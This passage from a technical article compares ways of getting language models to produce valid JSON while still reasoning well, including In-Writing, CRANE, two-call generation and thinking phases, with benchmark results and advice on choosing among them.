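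| Full JSON schema in the prompt | Only inside the JSON | 53 | 40 | 34 |
| Forced tool call | None | – | – | 10 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is large, and the general pattern agrees with Lee and colleagues' results. The order in the middle is less certain. GPT-4o scored 51% both with a separate reasoning round and in JSON mode, even though JSON mode ranks lower on room to reason. Differences of four or five problems could easily be due to chance. The full schema also scored low partly because of its extra content.

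### In-Writing and premature triggering

The In-Writing algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues published in January 2026 works like this:

1. The model writes freely, with no mask.
2. The software compares each new token with a short list of triggers.
3. When a trigger appears, the software drops that token and starts the mask at the beginning of the schema.
4. The model completes the JSON, and the response ends.

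In the first version, the triggers were an opening brace, which starts a JSON object, and the token that ends a model's response. But braces also appear in ordinary mathematics, such as the LaTeX fraction `\frac{14}{3}`, so a model that writes one halfway through a calculation has to stop and give its answer. Nguyen and colleagues call this premature triggering.

The second trigger lowered the accuracy of both Qwen models on GSM8K. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% with both triggers and 93.4% with only the end token. Qwen3-8B scored 79.1% with both and 91.8% with only the end token. Llama-3-8B scored 77.9% either way, presumably because it rarely wrote a brace. On Last Letter, where the working needs no formulas, the second trigger made little difference to any model.

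The fix is to use only the end token as the trigger. When the model finishes reasoning and generates that token, the software makes it write the JSON before stopping. This usually added 5 to 20 tokens of output. Every response in the January tests was valid, as were at least 99.6% in October, when the response format was somewhat different.

The January paper reports large gains for In-Writing over the two-call method, but it didn't use a mask to constrain the second call's output. In October, Nguyen and colleagues applied the same constraints to both methods and found that In-Writing scored only 0.4 to 2.8 points higher on GSM8K across nine models. On Last Letter, each method scored higher on some models.

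The model can still miscopy its result. In one GSM8K response, the prose ended with $52,500 but the JSON contained 52. In another, the prose ended with 0 but the JSON contained 30. Both prose answers were already wrong, but the same kind of error could spoil a correct one.

In-Writing uses the end of the response much as a server uses the end-of-thinking marker. The reasoning before it is ordinary visible text, which tends to be shorter than a thinking phase. Qwen3-8B averaged 188 tokens on GSM8K, including the JSON, and got 91.4% right. In Verma's tests on similar problems, the same model's thinking alone was more than twice as long. A thinking phase can't improve accuracy much on problems this easy. The October tests all had thinking off, so they don't show how In-Writing compares with a thinking phase on the same hard problems.

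### CRANE's delimiters

CRANE, the decoding method that Banerjee and colleagues propose alongside their theorem, can switch a grammar on and off several times in one response. Instructions and examples in the prompt get the model to put expressions between `<<` and `>>`. The software applies the grammar when it finds the opening delimiter and lifts it after the closing one, so the model can reason freely again.

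The main test was GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables instead of numbers and formulas as answers. CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than reasoning without a grammar in all nine models and used an average of 1 to 24 more tokens. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 29% to 38%.

The FOLIO task was to translate 203 reasoning problems into formal logic. Here the fully constrained baseline could also reason, but only in comments that the grammar allowed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0% without a grammar, 39.4% with reasoning in comments and 46.3% with CRANE. The comments resemble a reasoning field, so the result is further evidence that reasoning inside a format can be less effective than reasoning outside it.

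CRANE doesn't guarantee a valid final answer, because the model may never write the opening delimiter or may run out of tokens first. Between 88% and 100% of the expressions on GSM-Symbolic were valid, depending on the model.

The grammar can also interfere with the reasoning, because models write expressions in the middle of it as well as at the end. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the grammar had no `round()` function, so a model that needed to round a number had to use something else. They report much higher scores for In-Writing than for CRANE on the same dataset, such as 77% against 45% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. But they marked their own outputs by hand and accepted different kinds of division and rounding as equivalent, while CRANE's outputs were scored by a program that checked whether the formulas matched. They also added an instruction to the prompt. In-Writing may well be better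 here, but probably by less than 32 points.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods when a developer uses each one as intended:

| Method | Calls | Extra tokens | Guarantee of valid format | Does the reasoning see the format request? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking phase | 1 | Often hundreds or thousands | Yes, if enforced and the answer is complete | Yes, but the mask waits | The model skips thinking or runs out of tokens |
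| Two calls | 2 | Up to about double the total | Yes, if the second call is enforced | No | The second call changes the answer |
| Reasoning field | 1 | Few or none | Yes, if enforced and complete | Yes, and the mask covers it | The working is too short |
| Prose, then JSON | 1 | A second copy of the solution | No | Yes | The reply is cut short or the program can't find the JSON |
| In-Writing | 1 | About 5 to 20 | Almost always | Only if the prompt mentions it | The mask starts too early or the model miscopies |
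| CRANE | 1 | About 1 to 24 | Only between delimiters | Yes, and the mask covers expressions | The grammar lacks an operation or the model omits a delimiter |

For easy tasks, a small schema with a reasoning field is usually enough. Fan considers structured output safe when a model is more than 90% accurate without a format, and on GSM8K even the full JSON schema changed accuracy by no more than 4 points. But the threshold is only a rough guide, since GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of object-tracking problems in prose and its accuracy fell 24 points in JSON. A short test on the developer's own task is safer.

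For hard reasoning, the evidence favours thinking with a high token limit, because it recovers most of the format tax and usually improves the reasoning too. Two calls are better when a model has no thinking phase or when thinking lowers its accuracy. OLMo 3 7B solved 74% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in JSON with two calls and 54% with thinking. Combining the two methods can help, but only if the second prompt works well with that model.

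For writing, the two-call method has the best results, and thinking in the first call is worth testing.

When an application has to respond quickly, a thinking phase or a second call may add too much delay. A developer who runs an open-weight model can use In-Writing, which adds very few tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also count the shorter period of masking as an advantage, but Štulc and Drchal found that masking hardly slowed generation, so the token count probably matters more. Most commercial services don't let developers control the mask this closely, so the quickest option there is a reasoning field in a schema with as few other fields as possible.
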